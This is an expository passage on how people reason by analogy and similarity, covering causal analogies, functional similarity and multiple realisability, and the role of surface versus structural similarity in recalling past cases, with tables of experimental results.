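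Across all nine kinds of estimate, the full model's predictions correlated with the students' averages at 0.93.

### Do causal analogies need their own process?

Lee and Holyoak took the preventive-cause result as evidence against every existing model of analogy, including Gentner's, because all of them implied that a better overall match between base and target should make an inference stronger. Holyoak and colleagues proposed instead that people learn a causal model of the base, map the base to the target, transfer the causes and their strengths, and then "run" the new model to make predictions. In a later chapter, *Inferring Causal Relations by Analogy*, Holyoak and Lee also write that analogy often involves building and running a causal model.

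Holyoak and colleagues also repeat an objection that Lance Rips made in 1990. In structure-mapping theory, CAUSE matters because it is a higher-order relation, but AND can connect the same statements. "The sun is more massive than the planet, and the planet revolves around the sun" has the same form as a causal statement, but it gives us much less reason to infer anything about an atom. Myers and Gentner (2017), in *Analogical Inferences in Causal Systems*, reply that the theory has never treated CAUSE and AND alike. It gives weight to relations that constrain what they connect, such as CAUSE and PREVENT, and AND is not such a relation. This answers the objection, but only by using the meaning of the relations as well as their form.

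Gentner's side explains the preventive-cause result by proposing that people first map the causal relations onto the second animal, then use ordinary causal reasoning to predict what will happen there. Colhoun and Gentner tested this by varying where students read about the causes. For an animal with one producing and one preventive cause, the average estimate was between 36 and 43 whether students read about the causal relations with the first animal, with the second animal, or without any comparison. It rose to 66 when students also read that the first animal had the effect. People therefore seem to reason with a causal model in much the same way however they learned it, and a comparison adds evidence about how strong the causes are.

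Colhoun and Gentner also simulated the two processes with SME, followed by a simple vote that divides the number of producing causes by the total number of causes. If every cause counts equally, this gives 67% for an animal with all three causes, 100% without the preventive cause and 50% with one cause of each kind. Their students' estimates were 74, 89 and 46. But the vote gives 67% whatever happened to the first animal, so it can't explain why the students in the trovid experiment answered 74 in one case and 19 in the other. Colhoun and Gentner didn't claim that people use exactly this rule, and they noted that a more complex one could make better use of such evidence.

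They also defended the link between similarity and the strength of an analogy. They argued that because an analogy suggests many things about the target, we should count all of its inferences, not only the one about the effect. They had 22 students tick every inference that was probably true of the second animal, including inferences about which features cause or prevent the effect. On average, students ticked 81% of the inferences when the animal had all three causes, 54% when it lacked the preventive cause, and 41% when it lacked a producing cause. The similarity ratings followed the same order.

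However, the order depends on which inferences are on the list. When the second animal lacked the preventive cause, no students ticked the inference that it had this feature, and they ticked the inference that the feature tends to prevent the effect only 12% of the time. If we leave out inferences about the preventive cause for both animals, the order reverses, with averages of 85% for the animal without the preventive cause and 81% for the animal with it. The division into two processes is therefore a better defence of structure mapping than the count of inferences.

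Myers and Gentner tried to show that people transfer relations between causes, not just the separate strength of each cause. In their first experiment, 32 students judged a target animal with one producing cause and one preventive cause. Their average estimate was 62 when the same producing cause had overcome two preventive causes in the base animal, but 47 when the base animal had two producing causes and one preventive cause. Myers and Gentner think students noticed that one producing cause was stronger than both preventive causes together, and transferred this relation to the target.

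Their second experiment reused the base animal in which one cause had overcome two preventive ones. The average estimate was 62 when the target had one of those preventive causes, but 49 when its preventive cause was new. Myers and Gentner argue that a new preventive cause should have made no difference if people had simply concluded that the producing cause was extremely strong.

But the causal-model calculation also predicts both results. If one cause has overcome two preventive causes, it has a 2/3 chance of working next time, and each preventive cause has a 2/3 chance of failing. The effect then has a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 = 44%, compared with 37% when the base animal had two producing causes. A new preventive cause has only a 1/2 chance of failing, so the probability falls to 2/3 × 1/2 = 33%. The students' estimates were higher than these figures but differed in the same direction,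 so the experiments don't show which theory is right.

Causes can also affect the mapping itself. Lee and Holyoak (2010), in *Causal Models Interact with Structure Mapping to Guide Analogical Inference*, told 45 students about two types of an imaginary liver disease in rats. A hormone and an enzyme produced each type, and an antibody could partly prevent it. The body made the antibody in response to the enzyme in type A and in response to the hormone in type B. Students estimated how likely human patients were to have each type.

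| Patient's report | No antibody | Antibody present |
|---|---|---|
| names the specific hormone and enzyme | 92 | 74 |
| mentions only "a hormone" and "an enzyme" | 41 | 67 |

The antibody lowered the estimate when the names made the type obvious, because it helps to prevent the disease. Without the names, it raised the estimate because it showed which type of disease the patient's case matched. Lee and Holyoak accept that any of the major mapping programs could use the antibody this way, so this result doesn't require a special process for mapping causes either.

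An earlier study by Spellman and Holyoak is better evidence that causes guide mapping. When complex stories allowed two mappings that were equally good structurally, people preferred the one that preserved the causes relevant to their goal. But Gentner accepts that goals affect what people have in mind before they start mapping, and this effect could produce the same preference.

Both sides think that people carry a causal structure from base to target and then use it to reason about the target. They disagree about whether a theory of analogy should include that reasoning or leave it to a theory of causes. The preventive-cause experiments refute the idea that the overall match between two cases measures how well an analogy supports a particular conclusion, but they don't show that people map causes differently from other relations.

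### When people don't know the causes

People often have to judge whether two things share a property without knowing what causes it. In Rehder's experiments, students who had no explanation for the property relied heavily on overall similarity. Whether people use causal reasoning can also depend on the property. In experiments with food webs, people reasoned causally about diseases but relied on biological relatedness for genes.

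Relying on similarity can be sensible, because things that are alike in many ways may also share causes that nobody has identified. Kemp, Shafto and colleagues give an example in *Combining causal and similarity-based reasoning*. Tim, Tom and Zach all smoke, Tim has lung cancer, and Tom is Tim's identical twin. Suppose all we know about the causes of lung cancer is that smoking leads to it with a probability of 0.3. Based on smoking alone, Tom and Zach are equally at risk, but Tom is more at risk than Zach because he probably shares more of the unknown genetic and environmental factors that affect whether smoking leads to cancer.

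Their model treats these unknown factors as hidden switches. A cause produces its effect only if its switch is on, and similar animals or people are more likely to have the switch in the same position. To test the model, Kemp and colleagues taught 16 adults how three enzymes were related. In one version, the first enzyme stimulated production of the second, which led to the third. The participants then learned that a mouse had the first enzyme and predicted which enzymes a mouse, a rat, a squirrel and a sheep would have.

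Across four tasks, the predictions of a model that combined causes and similarity correlated with people's judgments at 0.91 to 0.97, compared with 0.68 to 0.93 for causes alone and 0.74 to 0.89 for similarity alone. Causes alone couldn't explain why people expected the rat to resemble the mouse more than the sheep did, and similarity alone couldn't explain why they expected the mouse to have the other enzymes because it had the first.

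This goes against Rehder's suggestion that people mostly use either a causal explanation or similarity, but not both. But the tasks differed in an important way. Rehder's students were given a specific cause for the property, while Kemp's participants had to predict enzymes in several animals without knowing whether most of them had the enzyme that starts the chain.

Similarity doesn't help when a case is equally similar to two others with different causes. In the liver disease experiment, students who could not tell which of the two types a patient's case matched mostly gave them equal probabilities. The estimates Myers and Gentner collected were also close to 50 when the target had an unfamiliar preventive cause.

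*Neural correlates of causal power judgments* reports that the more preventive causes people think of, the less readily they infer an effect from its cause. It gives the example of inferring that someone who takes medication for depression will get better. Confidence in such an inference therefore depends partly on what people happen to remember, and someone who can't think of any reason why the medication might fail may be too sure that it will work.

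## Functional similarity: shared roles and purposes

Two things are functionally similar when they do the same job, even if their mechanisms differ. Most people can tell that a kitchen clock and a church clock are similar in this way, though few could explain what makes the hands of either one move. How much anyone can conclude from functional similarity depends on what "function" means and on how many different mechanisms can do the job.

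### Three senses of function

A thing's "function" can mean what it does or is able to do, what someone uses it for, or what its maker designed it for. A screwdriver can turn screws, lever things up and conduct electricity. It was designed for screws, but its owner may use it only to open tins of paint. This screwdriver has the same use as a paint-tin opener but a different designed purpose.

Natural selection can give an organ a function without a designer. In *Function Without Purpose*, Amundson and Lauder (1994) quote a definition by the philosopher Larry Wright that covers both organs and designed objects: the function of X is F if X is there because it does F, and F is a result of X's being there. People have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood and so kept them alive. The thumping sound that hearts make is a side effect, because it is not why people have them.

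The philosopher Robert Cummins defined function without reference to history. On his account, something a part can do is its function if it helps explain some ability of the whole system. For example, the heart's pumping helps explain how the body delivers oxygen. A part's function therefore depends on which ability someone wants to explain. If someone wants to explain how the body gives a doctor audible signs of a faulty valve, making a sound could count as one of the heart's functions.

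The two definitions differ on things that don't work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) gives the example of a heart with a hole in its dividing wall that can't circulate enough blood to sustain life. Under Cummins's definition, this heart lacks the function of circulating blood. If function depends on past selection, the heart has the function but fails to perform it. Two things can then share a purpose without performing equally well, as this heart and a healthy one do.

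A trait's current use can also differ from the one selection originally favoured. Feathers probably evolved to keep animals warm and only later became useful for flight, according to Sterelny and Griffiths's *Sex and Death* (1999).

Amundson and Lauder defend Cummins's sense of "function" because biologists can rarely establish what selection favoured in the distant past but can measure what a part does now. For some anatomists, a part's functions even include abilities that the animal never uses. They might test a muscle at 40% of its resting length, although the muscle never contracts by more than 10% in the animal's life. They use a separate term, "biological role", for what the animal does with the part in its environment.

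### Clocks, motors and generators

In a mechanical clock, a falling weight or an unwinding spring drives a set of gears, and a pendulum or balance wheel lets the gears advance one step at a time. In a quartz clock, a battery keeps a small crystal vibrating, usually 32,768 times a second. A circuit halves this rate 15 times to produce one pulse a second (32,768 is 2^15), and the pulses drive a motor that turns the hands. Because both clocks have the function of telling the time, we can infer that they should show four o'clock at the same moment, but not that they need the same source of power.

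The two clocks still share an abstract pattern, since each counts something that repeats regularly. But devices with the same function don't always share even this pattern. A sundial, for example, tells the time without counting anything.

An electric motor and a generator are the opposite case. In their simplest form, both consist of a coil of wire that can turn in a magnetic field. Sending a current through the coil makes it turn, and turning the coil produces a voltage. The motor therefore converts electrical energy into motion, and the generator converts motion into electrical energy. If the magnets are permanent and we ignore losses, the same constant k applies in both directions:

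torque = k × current

voltage = k × speed of rotation

Suppose someone spins the coil at 100 radians a second, or about 955 turns a minute, and measures 10 volts. Then k is 0.1, and a current of 5 amps will produce a torque of 0.5 newton metres. Testing the machine as a generator therefore lets us predict its torque as a motor, which we could not do from its function alone. Electric cars use one machine for both jobs, as a motor when they speed up and as a generator when they brake.

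### Analogous and homologous organs

In 1843 the anatomist Richard Owen gave biologists terms for this contrast. He called parts of different animals analogous if they have the same function, and homologous if they are "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function". He identified the same organ mainly by its position and connections in a common body plan. After Darwin, biologists explained homology by descent, so two organs are homologous if they derive from one organ in a common ancestor. Many now use "analogous" only for similar functions that evolved separately, but under Owen's definitions two organs could be both analogous and homologous.

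| Pair | Same function? | Same ancestral organ? |
|---|---|---|
| insect's wing and bird's wing | yes, flight | no |
| bat's wing and bird's wing | yes, flight | yes as forelimbs, no as wings |
| penguin's flipper and gull's wing | no, swimming and flight | yes, a bird's wing |

The bat and the bird need two answers in the last column because their common ancestor had forelimbs but couldn't fly. Someone who had dissected only birds could correctly predict that a bat's wing grows from a limb bud in the embryo and has one bone in the upper arm, two in the forearm, and then a wrist and fingers. But they would be wrong to expect feathers, because a bat's wing is mostly skin stretched between very long fingers. None of the predictions about bones would hold for an insect, whose wings are thin outgrowths of its body wall.

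The shared function supports predictions about performance instead. In level flight at a steady speed, the lift from the wings has to equal the animal's weight, W:

W = ½ρv²SC

Here ρ is the density of the air, v is the animal's speed, S is the area of its wings, and C depends on their shape and angle. If C is the same, an animal with four times as much weight per square centimetre of wing has to fly twice as fast. This applies to a gliding bird, a gliding bat and an aeroplane, whatever their wings are made of. Flapping insects need a more complicated formula, but to stay at the same height, they must still produce an average upward force equal to their weight over each wingbeat.

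Homology can mislead someone about performance. Penguin flippers are modified wings, and *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015) describes how the bones became solid, sturdier and flattened, which makes them better for diving. Someone reasoning from a gull's wing could predict which bones a flipper contains much better than what a penguin can do with it.

### When people group things by function

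Infants can generalise by function before they can talk. Medin and colleagues describe a 1991 study in which Kolstad and Baillargeon gave infants aged 10 to 12 months experience with particular cups. The infants generalised to other objects by overall similarity when they lacked specific knowledge of what makes a container work. When they had experienced how a bottom helps hold a substance in, they generalised by that property instead.

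Knowing a function can also make infants rely more on appearance. In a 2002 experiment cited by Booth, Schuler and Zajicek (2010), infants of 14 and 18 months were more willing to extend a new category to similar-looking objects if they had learned what the objects did. Infants may infer from the function that the objects form a kind, then use appearance to recognise other members.

Other evidence favours shape. Medin and colleagues describe experiments in which an adult showed young children an object and asked them to find another. When the adult called the object a "wug", the children relied more on shape, and less on size or texture, than when the adult gave it no name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* cites evidence that ideas of function and intention affect how children classify objects only quite late in development. These findings are easier to reconcile if we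 separate the senses of function, since an infant can see that a cup holds things but not what its maker intended.

Many psychologists thought that function was the core of adults' concepts such as chair and pencil. Lance Rips found that people tended to classify an object that looked like an umbrella as a lampshade if its maker had produced it for use as one. In *Does Function Provide a Core for Artifact Concepts?*, Malt and Johnson (1989) tested whether function is necessary or sufficient for category membership.

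The researchers first asked people to describe the functions of common objects in enough detail to distinguish them from similar ones. They then wrote descriptions of 12 kinds of object. To test whether function was sufficient for category membership, they kept each object's function but changed its physical features. For example, they described a rubber object with buckles across the back and sleeves ending in gloves, which people wore over a shirt for extra warmth. Forty people rated whether each object belonged to the category, in this case sweaters, from 1 ("definitely is not") to 7 ("definitely is").

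The test of necessity used objects with their normal features but a changed function. One object was wedge-shaped, with a sail, an anchor and wooden sides. In the related version, it held dangerous criminals offshore. In the bizarre version, it sheltered and transported marine animals returning to the wild. In the last version, it collected samples of sea life automatically and nobody could ever go on board, which ruled out carrying people. Fifty-six people rated these descriptions.

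| Description | Average rating | Kinds rated above the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| odd features, normal function | 4.35 | 7 of 12 |
| normal features, related function | 5.17 | 11 of 12 |
| normal features, bizarre function | 4.67 | 9 of 12 |
| normal features, normal function ruled out | 4.14 | 7 of 12 |

When both the features and the function were normal, the averages were 6.58 in the first experiment and 6.54 in the second. Malt and Johnson concluded that function is neither sufficient nor necessary. The argument that it isn't sufficient is fairly good, because people tended to reject five of the 12 kinds despite their normal function. The argument that it isn't necessary is weaker, because an average of 4.14 is very close to 4, which meant "can't decide", and an automatic vessel for collecting samples still carries something across water.

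Malt and Johnson anticipated the objection that they had defined the functions too narrowly. They replied that a broader function, such as holding things up in water, would also fit rafts and life preservers, so it couldn't determine what counts as a boat. This is a good argument against the view that function alone determines what belongs to a category. But changing the features and ruling out the function lowered the ratings by similar amounts (2.2 and 2.4 points), so the argument doesn't show that function matters less than appearance.

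The psychologist Paul Bloom proposed in 1996 that people classify an artefact by what they think its maker intended it to be. Appearance and use are evidence of that intention. A broken chair is still a chair because someone clearly meant to make one, and the rubber garment is a doubtful sweater because someone trying to make a sweater would be unlikely to produce it. Kelemen and Carey (2007) defend a related view, the design stance, in which an artefact's essence is the function its designer intended, and this function determines its kind, its surface properties and the uses it can serve.

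The rubber garment is described as "used" for warmth, but the vessels are described as "made" for their odd purposes, so their intended function was unusual. People's willingness to accept many such objects is a problem for the design stance. It is less of a problem for Bloom's theory, because someone can intend to make a boat for an unusual purpose. But his theory is also harder to test, because almost any effect of appearance or function could be explained as an effect on the intention that people infer.

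### One function, many mechanisms

A spring trap, a sticky board and a box with a one-way door can all catch mice. Philosophers call a function multiply realisable if different mechanisms can perform it. The idea became prominent in 1967, when Hilary Putnam used it to argue that pain can't be identical to one kind of brain state. Humans, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, but their brains are very different. *Multiple Realizability* (Polger, 2024) gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on structures called mushroom bodies in bees.

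Multiple realisability makes it risky to infer how something works, or how it will fail, from what it does. Suppose a clock has stopped and we want to know whether its battery is flat. We have to consider every mechanism the clock might have:

P(fault | function) = Σ P(mechanism | function) × P(fault | mechanism)

The symbol Σ means we add the results for all the mechanisms. If 95% of kitchen clocks are quartz, and a flat battery is the fault in 80% of stopped quartz clocks, the chance of a flat battery is 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%, assuming non-quartz clocks have no battery. If only 10% of the clocks in an antique shop are quartz, the chance there is 8%. The clocks have the same function in both places, so the difference comes entirely from what we know about their likely mechanisms. Likewise, knowing that a rotary blood pump does the heart's job gave no reason to expect that its rotor would damage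 a protein in the blood.

The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro doubted that there are many interesting cases of multiple realisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, he argued that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design aren't such a case, because the metal makes no difference to how they remove corks. A corkscrew with two levers and a waiter's corkscrew do work differently, but Shapiro argued that they therefore share few causal properties, and that any laws true of both are "numbingly dull", such as the law that corkscrews can remove corks. If he is right, a shared function supports hardly any inferences beyond the function itself.

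Weiskopf (2020), in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, replies with the eyes of horseshoe crabs and mammals. In both, an active light-sensitive cell reduces the signals from its neighbours, which sharpens contrast. This is called lateral inhibition. As a simple example, suppose each cell's output is the light it receives minus 20% of the light that its two neighbours receive:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 | Cell 7 |
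|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Output | 6 | 6 | 5.6 | 7.2 | 8.4 | 10 | 9.6 |

(The cells beyond each end receive the same light as the end cells.) The output dips just before the light starts to increase and peaks where the increase stops. Humans see a dark stripe and a bright stripe, called Mach bands, at such places, and experiments suggest that horseshoe crabs and cats perceive them too. Sharing a function can therefore support a prediction that isn't obvious from the word "eye", such as that an animal sees stripes that aren't there.

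The same example shows the limits of such inferences. The crab's cells form a loose tangle of fibres and use histamine as their chemical messenger, while the mammal's retina has neat layers and uses GABA. Engineers have also built silicon retinas with lateral inhibition and similar electrical responses, but a substance that blocks the release of chemical messengers would have no effect on them. Weiskopf adds that lateral inhibition may not explain Mach bands, because they don't seem to appear at sudden edges, where simple inhibition models also predict them.

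### When constraints narrow the possibilities

An inference from function to mechanism is stronger when few mechanisms could do the job. Describing the function more precisely can narrow the list. Octopus and primate eyes both enable an animal to see, but the philosopher Mark Couch points out that they respond to different light and have different reaction times. These differences come from their pigments, their retinas and the way they focus. The philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale make a similar point about brains, arguing that multiple realisation looks common because people describe mental functions loosely and brain states in great detail.

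Shapiro also argues that evolution can build a visual system in only a few ways, and that this is why lateral inhibition keeps recurring. Weiskopf accepts that there may be such constraints but says many are functional. We could infer from them that a newly discovered animal's eye probably uses lateral inhibition, but not which cells or chemicals produce it.

An experiment on ferrets suggests that a job can shape the mechanism that performs it. Researchers redirected nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally processes sound, and the animals could still see to some extent. Polger describes this as a famous apparent case of multiple realisation. But the animals saw much worse than normal ferrets, and the rewired area had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of a normal visual area.

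Common ancestry is another constraint, which is why neuroscientists can learn about human vision from macaques. It can also matter in much more distant relatives, such as fruit flies, sea slugs and mice, which use the same chain of molecules to turn short-term memories into long-term ones. Researchers have altered a single protein in this chain to breed animals that form short-term memories normally but can't make them last. Insects have no hippocampus, so the effects of hippocampal damage in humans are a poor guide to how an insect's memory fails. A drug that blocks one of the shared molecules may well impair long-term memory in both insects and humans, but it would not affect a memory chip.

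## Which kind of similarity brings past cases to mind

In a problem published by the psychologist Karl Duncker in 1945, a patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue around it, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they do damage only where they meet. Only about 10% of students think of this.

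In the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had students read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once, then try the tumour problem. About 30% solved it, and about 75% did once the researchers hinted that the story might help. Since 10% would have found the solution without any story, Holyoak and Koh estimate that only about 20% thought of the fortress unprompted. Another 45% or so could use the story but did not think of it without the hint.

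The fortress is a distant analogue of the tumour, and an imperfect one because the general is protecting his soldiers from their surroundings, while the doctor is protecting the tissue around the tumour from the rays. Mark Keane ran a version of the experiment that dealt with this difference and got much the same result. He also tried a story about a surgeon, which resembles the tumour problem both on the surface and in structure. Gentner and colleagues report that people thought of the surgeon story much more often than the general's, but could apply either equally well once they had it in mind.

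### Stories recalled after a week

The experiment with Karla the hawk, in which students recalled many more stories with similar characters than stories with similar plots, was the second of four by Gentner and colleagues. In the first, 30 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same recall task, but no pair of stories shared all three of characters, events and plot. The same students then rated how sound the matches were.

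| The partner shares with the original | Rated soundness | Originals recalled |
|---|---|---|
| events and plot | 4.40 | 44% |
| characters and events | 2.80 | 78% |
| events only | 2.74 | 25% |

The students therefore mostly remembered matches that they themselves considered poor. The instructions may have exaggerated this by describing a bad match as "superficial", which could have made students rate matches with similar characters lower. The researchers removed that wording for the second experiment, and the pattern of ratings stayed the same.

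These results contradict two common views of memory. Some designers of reasoning programs assumed that people file experiences under abstract headings, such as goals and causes, which would make a shared plot the best reminder. In many mathematical models of memory, recall depends on overall similarity, but recall in the second experiment did not follow the similarity ratings.

Shared characters and events may suggest a plot, so readers could still be recalling earlier stories by abstract headings. For example, a story in which one country invades another may remind a reader how wars usually go, and that plot may then bring back an earlier story. Gentner and colleagues tested this in a third experiment with partners that shared only characters. In one original, a small country conquers its neighbour and offers it to a warlike power in exchange for its own safety, but the power overruns both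 countries. The partner is also about two weak countries and a strong one, but they compete for tourists until a hurricane bankrupts all three. Partners like this brought back 17% of the originals, compared with 7% for partners that shared events and plot but not characters. Partners that shared both characters and events brought back 52%, so characters alone account for only part of the effect.

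The fourth experiment tested whether students had forgotten the plots or never taken them in. In it, 27 new students read the original stories and a week later chose which of two partner stories better matched one they had read. When both partners had characters similar to the original's, students chose the one with the same plot 82% of the time, so they must have remembered the plots. When neither partner had similar characters, they chose the one with the same plot only 55% of the time, close to chance. Gentner and colleagues concluded that people store the plot but can't retrieve it without surface similarities to prompt them.

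This is good evidence that students remembered what happened to Karla and in what order, but weaker evidence that they had stored the plot in a form general enough to match a story about countries. A student may have remembered that a hawk gave a hunter feathers and he stopped shooting at her, without thinking of it as generosity that turns an enemy into a friend. Much of the later dispute is about this difference.

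### One change to the surface, one to the structure

Holyoak and Koh found that surface and structure mattered about equally. They wrote a story in which a laser could repair the broken filament of a light bulb, but a beam strong enough to do so would break the glass. The solution is to aim several weak lasers at the filament from different directions. In some versions, ultrasound replaces the laser, which makes the story look less like one about X-rays. In others, the glass is not at risk, but no single machine is powerful enough. This changes the structure, because the solution still requires several machines but no longer requires aiming them from different directions.

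About 15 students read each version, did unrelated puzzles and then tried the tumour problem. Afterwards the researchers gave them a hint by asking what solution the story suggested.

| Version of the story | Solved before the hint | Solved before or after it |
|---|---|---|
| laser, fragile glass | 69% | 75% |
| ultrasound, fragile glass | 38% | 81% |
| laser, machines too weak | 33% | 60% |
| ultrasound, machines too weak | 13% | 47% |

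Before the hint, replacing the laser hurt performance about as much as changing the difficulty, but after the hint, only changing the difficulty did. Both teams therefore agree that surface similarity has more effect on whether people think of a case than on whether they can use it.

The equal effects of the surface and structural changes before the hint are harder to interpret. The comparison involved only one change of each kind, and a bigger surface change, such as replacing the laser with an army, would presumably have reduced the number of solutions more. Gentner and colleagues also point out that people trying to solve a problem may recall a story, see that it doesn't help and never mention it. Counting solutions would then underestimate how often surface similarity brings a useless case to mind.

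Holyoak and Koh also showed that people can transfer a solution without prompting when the cases are fairly close. In their study, 21 psychology students had learned the tumour problem from their textbook three to seven days before coming to the laboratory. Of these, 81% solved the light-bulb problem, compared with 10% of students whose textbooks did not include the tumour problem.

Superficial similarity can also lead people to the wrong method. Brian Ross taught students six principles of probability, each with its own story line, such as one about a drunk and his keys. When a test problem reused one of these story lines, students did better than on a problem with a new story line if it required the principle taught with that story, and worse if it required a different one. Thomas Gilovich similarly found that people's advice on invented international crises depended partly on superficial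 resemblances to real historical events.

### MAC/FAC

Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994) proposed the MAC/FAC model ("many are called but few are chosen") to explain why people value structural similarity when they compare two cases, rely on surface similarity when they search memory, and still occasionally recall a distant analogue. The model searches memory in two stages because comparing the structure of a new situation with that of every remembered situation would take far too long.

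In the first stage, MAC, the program reduces each case to a content vector, a list of how often each term occurs in the description of the case. The list includes terms for relations, such as CAUSE, but not which things they connect, so "the attack caused the gift" and "the gift caused the attack" have the same content vector. To compare two cases, the program multiplies their counts for each term and adds up the results (a dot product).

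Suppose Karla's story is the new case, and memory contains the story of the dying eagle and the story of the two countries at peace. With invented counts, the calculation looks like this:

| Term | Karla | Dying eagle | Two countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| HUNTER | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| FEATHERS | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| COUNTRY | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| COMPUTERS | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| ATTACK | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GIVE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
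| PROMISE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CAUSE | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Dot product with Karla | | 15 | 12 |

The program forwards the best match and any other match that scores within 10% of it, which here means at least 13.5. It therefore forwards the dying eagle but not the two countries.

In the second stage, FAC, the structure-mapping engine compares the new case in detail with each of the few that remain. It would have scored the two countries above the dying eagle, but the first stage had already screened out the countries. A system that selects for structure in its final stage can therefore still recall mostly surface matches. This does little harm if things that look alike usually work alike, because many of the cases that pass the first stage will then match well in structure too.

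Gentner and colleagues tested the model on nine of their 20 sets of stories. With 36 stories in memory and the nine originals as cues, the first stage passed on an average of 3.3 stories and the second kept 1.5. The program's recall rates followed the same order as the students': 78% for stories that shared everything with the cue, 44% for those that shared characters and events, 11% for those that shared events and plot, and 0% for those that shared only events.

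However, the program's results match the students' only in order. In another test, with fewer stories in memory, the program recalled 67% of the originals when the cue was a distant analogue, while students in the second and third experiments recalled 12% or less. The program also always recalls something, whereas people often recall nothing.

### Memories from everyday life

Outside the laboratory, people seem to come up with distant analogies easily. In 2000 Isabelle Blanchette and Kevin Dunbar asked students for analogies that could influence public opinion on eliminating a government's budget deficit. *Un nuevo paradigma experimental para resolver un viejo problema* (Minervino, Ceccacci Sawicki and Trench, 2025) reports that about 80% of the analogies came from subjects far from economics. But when Blanchette and Dunbar gave people ready-made cases to recall, surface similarity again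 strongly influenced which ones they recalled. They concluded that earlier research had underestimated people's ability to use structure.

One defence of this conclusion is that people who read 32 dull laboratory stories in half an hour have little reason to think about what each one means, whereas they have often thought about the events of their own lives. Minervino and colleagues reply that Blanchette and Dunbar could not tell whether students remembered their analogies or made them up, and could not know how many suitable memories the students had from economics and from everything else.

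Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino tried to control for both problems in *The Role of Surface Similarity in Analogical Retrieval* (2014). They found a strong effect of surface similarity in two experiments, one using scenes from popular films and the other using people's own memories. In the memory experiment, participants had to talk someone out of a plan, such as putting a favourite fruit into every dessert and drink. A close analogue would be the memory of eating so much of a new food that it became disgusting, and a distant one the memory of playing a video game until it became boring. People recalled 45% of the close analogues and 16.5% of the distant ones.

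Both of these memories share the structure of the plan, so the experiment shows that surface similarity helps when the structure is already right, but not which of the two is stronger when they conflict. To study that question, Raynal, Clément and Sander (2018), in *Structural similarity superiority in a free-recall reminding paradigm*, gave 97 people a short description of an everyday event and asked for any real memories it called up. In one description, someone keeps putting off a trip to a do-it-yourself shop for a light bulb. In another, someone avoids a photographer's exhibition by claiming to have forgotten their glasses.

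| The memory shares with the description | All 312 memories | Each person's first memory |
|---|---|---|
| structure only | 46.1% | 51.6% |
| surface only | 27.6% | 23.7% |
| both | 11.9% | 18.3% |
| neither | 14.4% | 6.4% |

Structural matches outnumbered surface matches even among the first memories people wrote down, so people had not run out of surface matches. But most people have put things off many more times than they have bought things at do-it-yourself shops. Suppose someone has 100 memories of putting things off and 10 of such shops, and each shop memory is five times as likely to come to mind. The expected ratio is then 100 to 50, so two thirds of the memories recalled would still share only the structure. Minervino and colleagues make this objection in general terms, and it means we can't tell from the percentages which kind of similarity is the better reminder.

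### What counts as a surface match?

The stories of the dying eagle and Karla differ mainly in their endings, although they are supposed to match only on the surface. In both, a bird gives a hunter feathers and the hunter promises to leave birds like her alone. If readers recall Karla because of that bargain, they are using structural similarity. Raynal, Clément and Sander (2020) therefore wrote surface matches with no plot in common in *Are Superficially Dissimilar Analogs better retrieved than Superficially Similar Disanalogs?*

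In the target story, a pizza maker named Luigi gives a new competitor advice on improving his pizzas, and the competitor gratefully moves his business elsewhere. One of the earlier stories had the same plot but was about two girls attracted to the same boy. Another was about two pizza makers in Italian suits who later put on German clothes and sold sausages. According to the University of Geneva, 81.5% of 81 adults were reminded of the story with the same plot, and 18.5% were reminded of the one about the other pizza makers. The share reminded of the same plot stayed at about 80% when the researchers added more stories about pizza makers or made people wait up to 45 minutes.

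This removed the shared plot, but it also removed nearly every shared event, so the two pizza stories have little in common beyond their characters and setting. Participants had also read so few stories that they could have compared the target with each one in turn, which nobody could do with a lifetime of memories.

In *Accessing Distant Analogs Over Superficial Matches*, Trench, Tavernini and colleagues (2020) separated surface matches that share events with the target story from those that don't. In one target story, a tennis player keeps boasting about his girlfriend until an annoyed friend takes her to a party and later begins a relationship with her. In the distant analogue, a scientist boasts about a theory until a student steals it. One surface match has a footballer's wife, a party and boasting, but the boasting comes after she has left him and isn't why she left. In the other, which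 has only similar people and objects, a footballer takes his teammates to a party and meets a beautiful woman he owes money to.

Each of 60 students read the distant analogues together with one kind of surface match. In a second experiment with 60 more students, the researchers made the analogues more distant. For instance, they replaced the boastful scientist with a rich family whose poorer neighbours use its playground while the family is away.

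In *Structural vs. Superficial Similarity During Unprompted Analogical Retrieval*, Minervino and Trench (2022) then took the question outside the laboratory again, but this time they could check whether participants had the relevant memories. Argentine adults read a story about geologists who recreate the quakes of one of Saturn's moons in the Arizona desert. An official doubts that they can control such forces and inspects the site in a helicopter flown by a rescue firefighter. The safety barrier fails and the project ends. The story has the plot of *Jurassic Park*, but its earthquake, geologists and helicopter come from the disaster film *San Andreas*. Participants reported any film that had come to mind and then took a quiz on both plots.

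A second experiment used news events. The target was about a Canadian animal-protection society that banned beaver hunting and whose members were then caught hunting beavers. The structural match was a birthday party held at the Argentine president's residence during a lockdown the president had imposed. The surface match was an invasion of a wealthy Buenos Aires suburb by capybaras, which are large rodents like beavers.

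These recall rates come from Gentner and colleagues and from the main experiments in which a surface match competed with a distant analogue. The rates for the film and news experiments include only people who knew both cases (50 and 52 people, respectively).

| Experiment | What the surface match shares with the cue | Surface match recalled | Distant analogue recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentner and colleagues, first | characters and events | 78% | 44% |
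| Gentner and colleagues, third | characters only | 17% | 7% |
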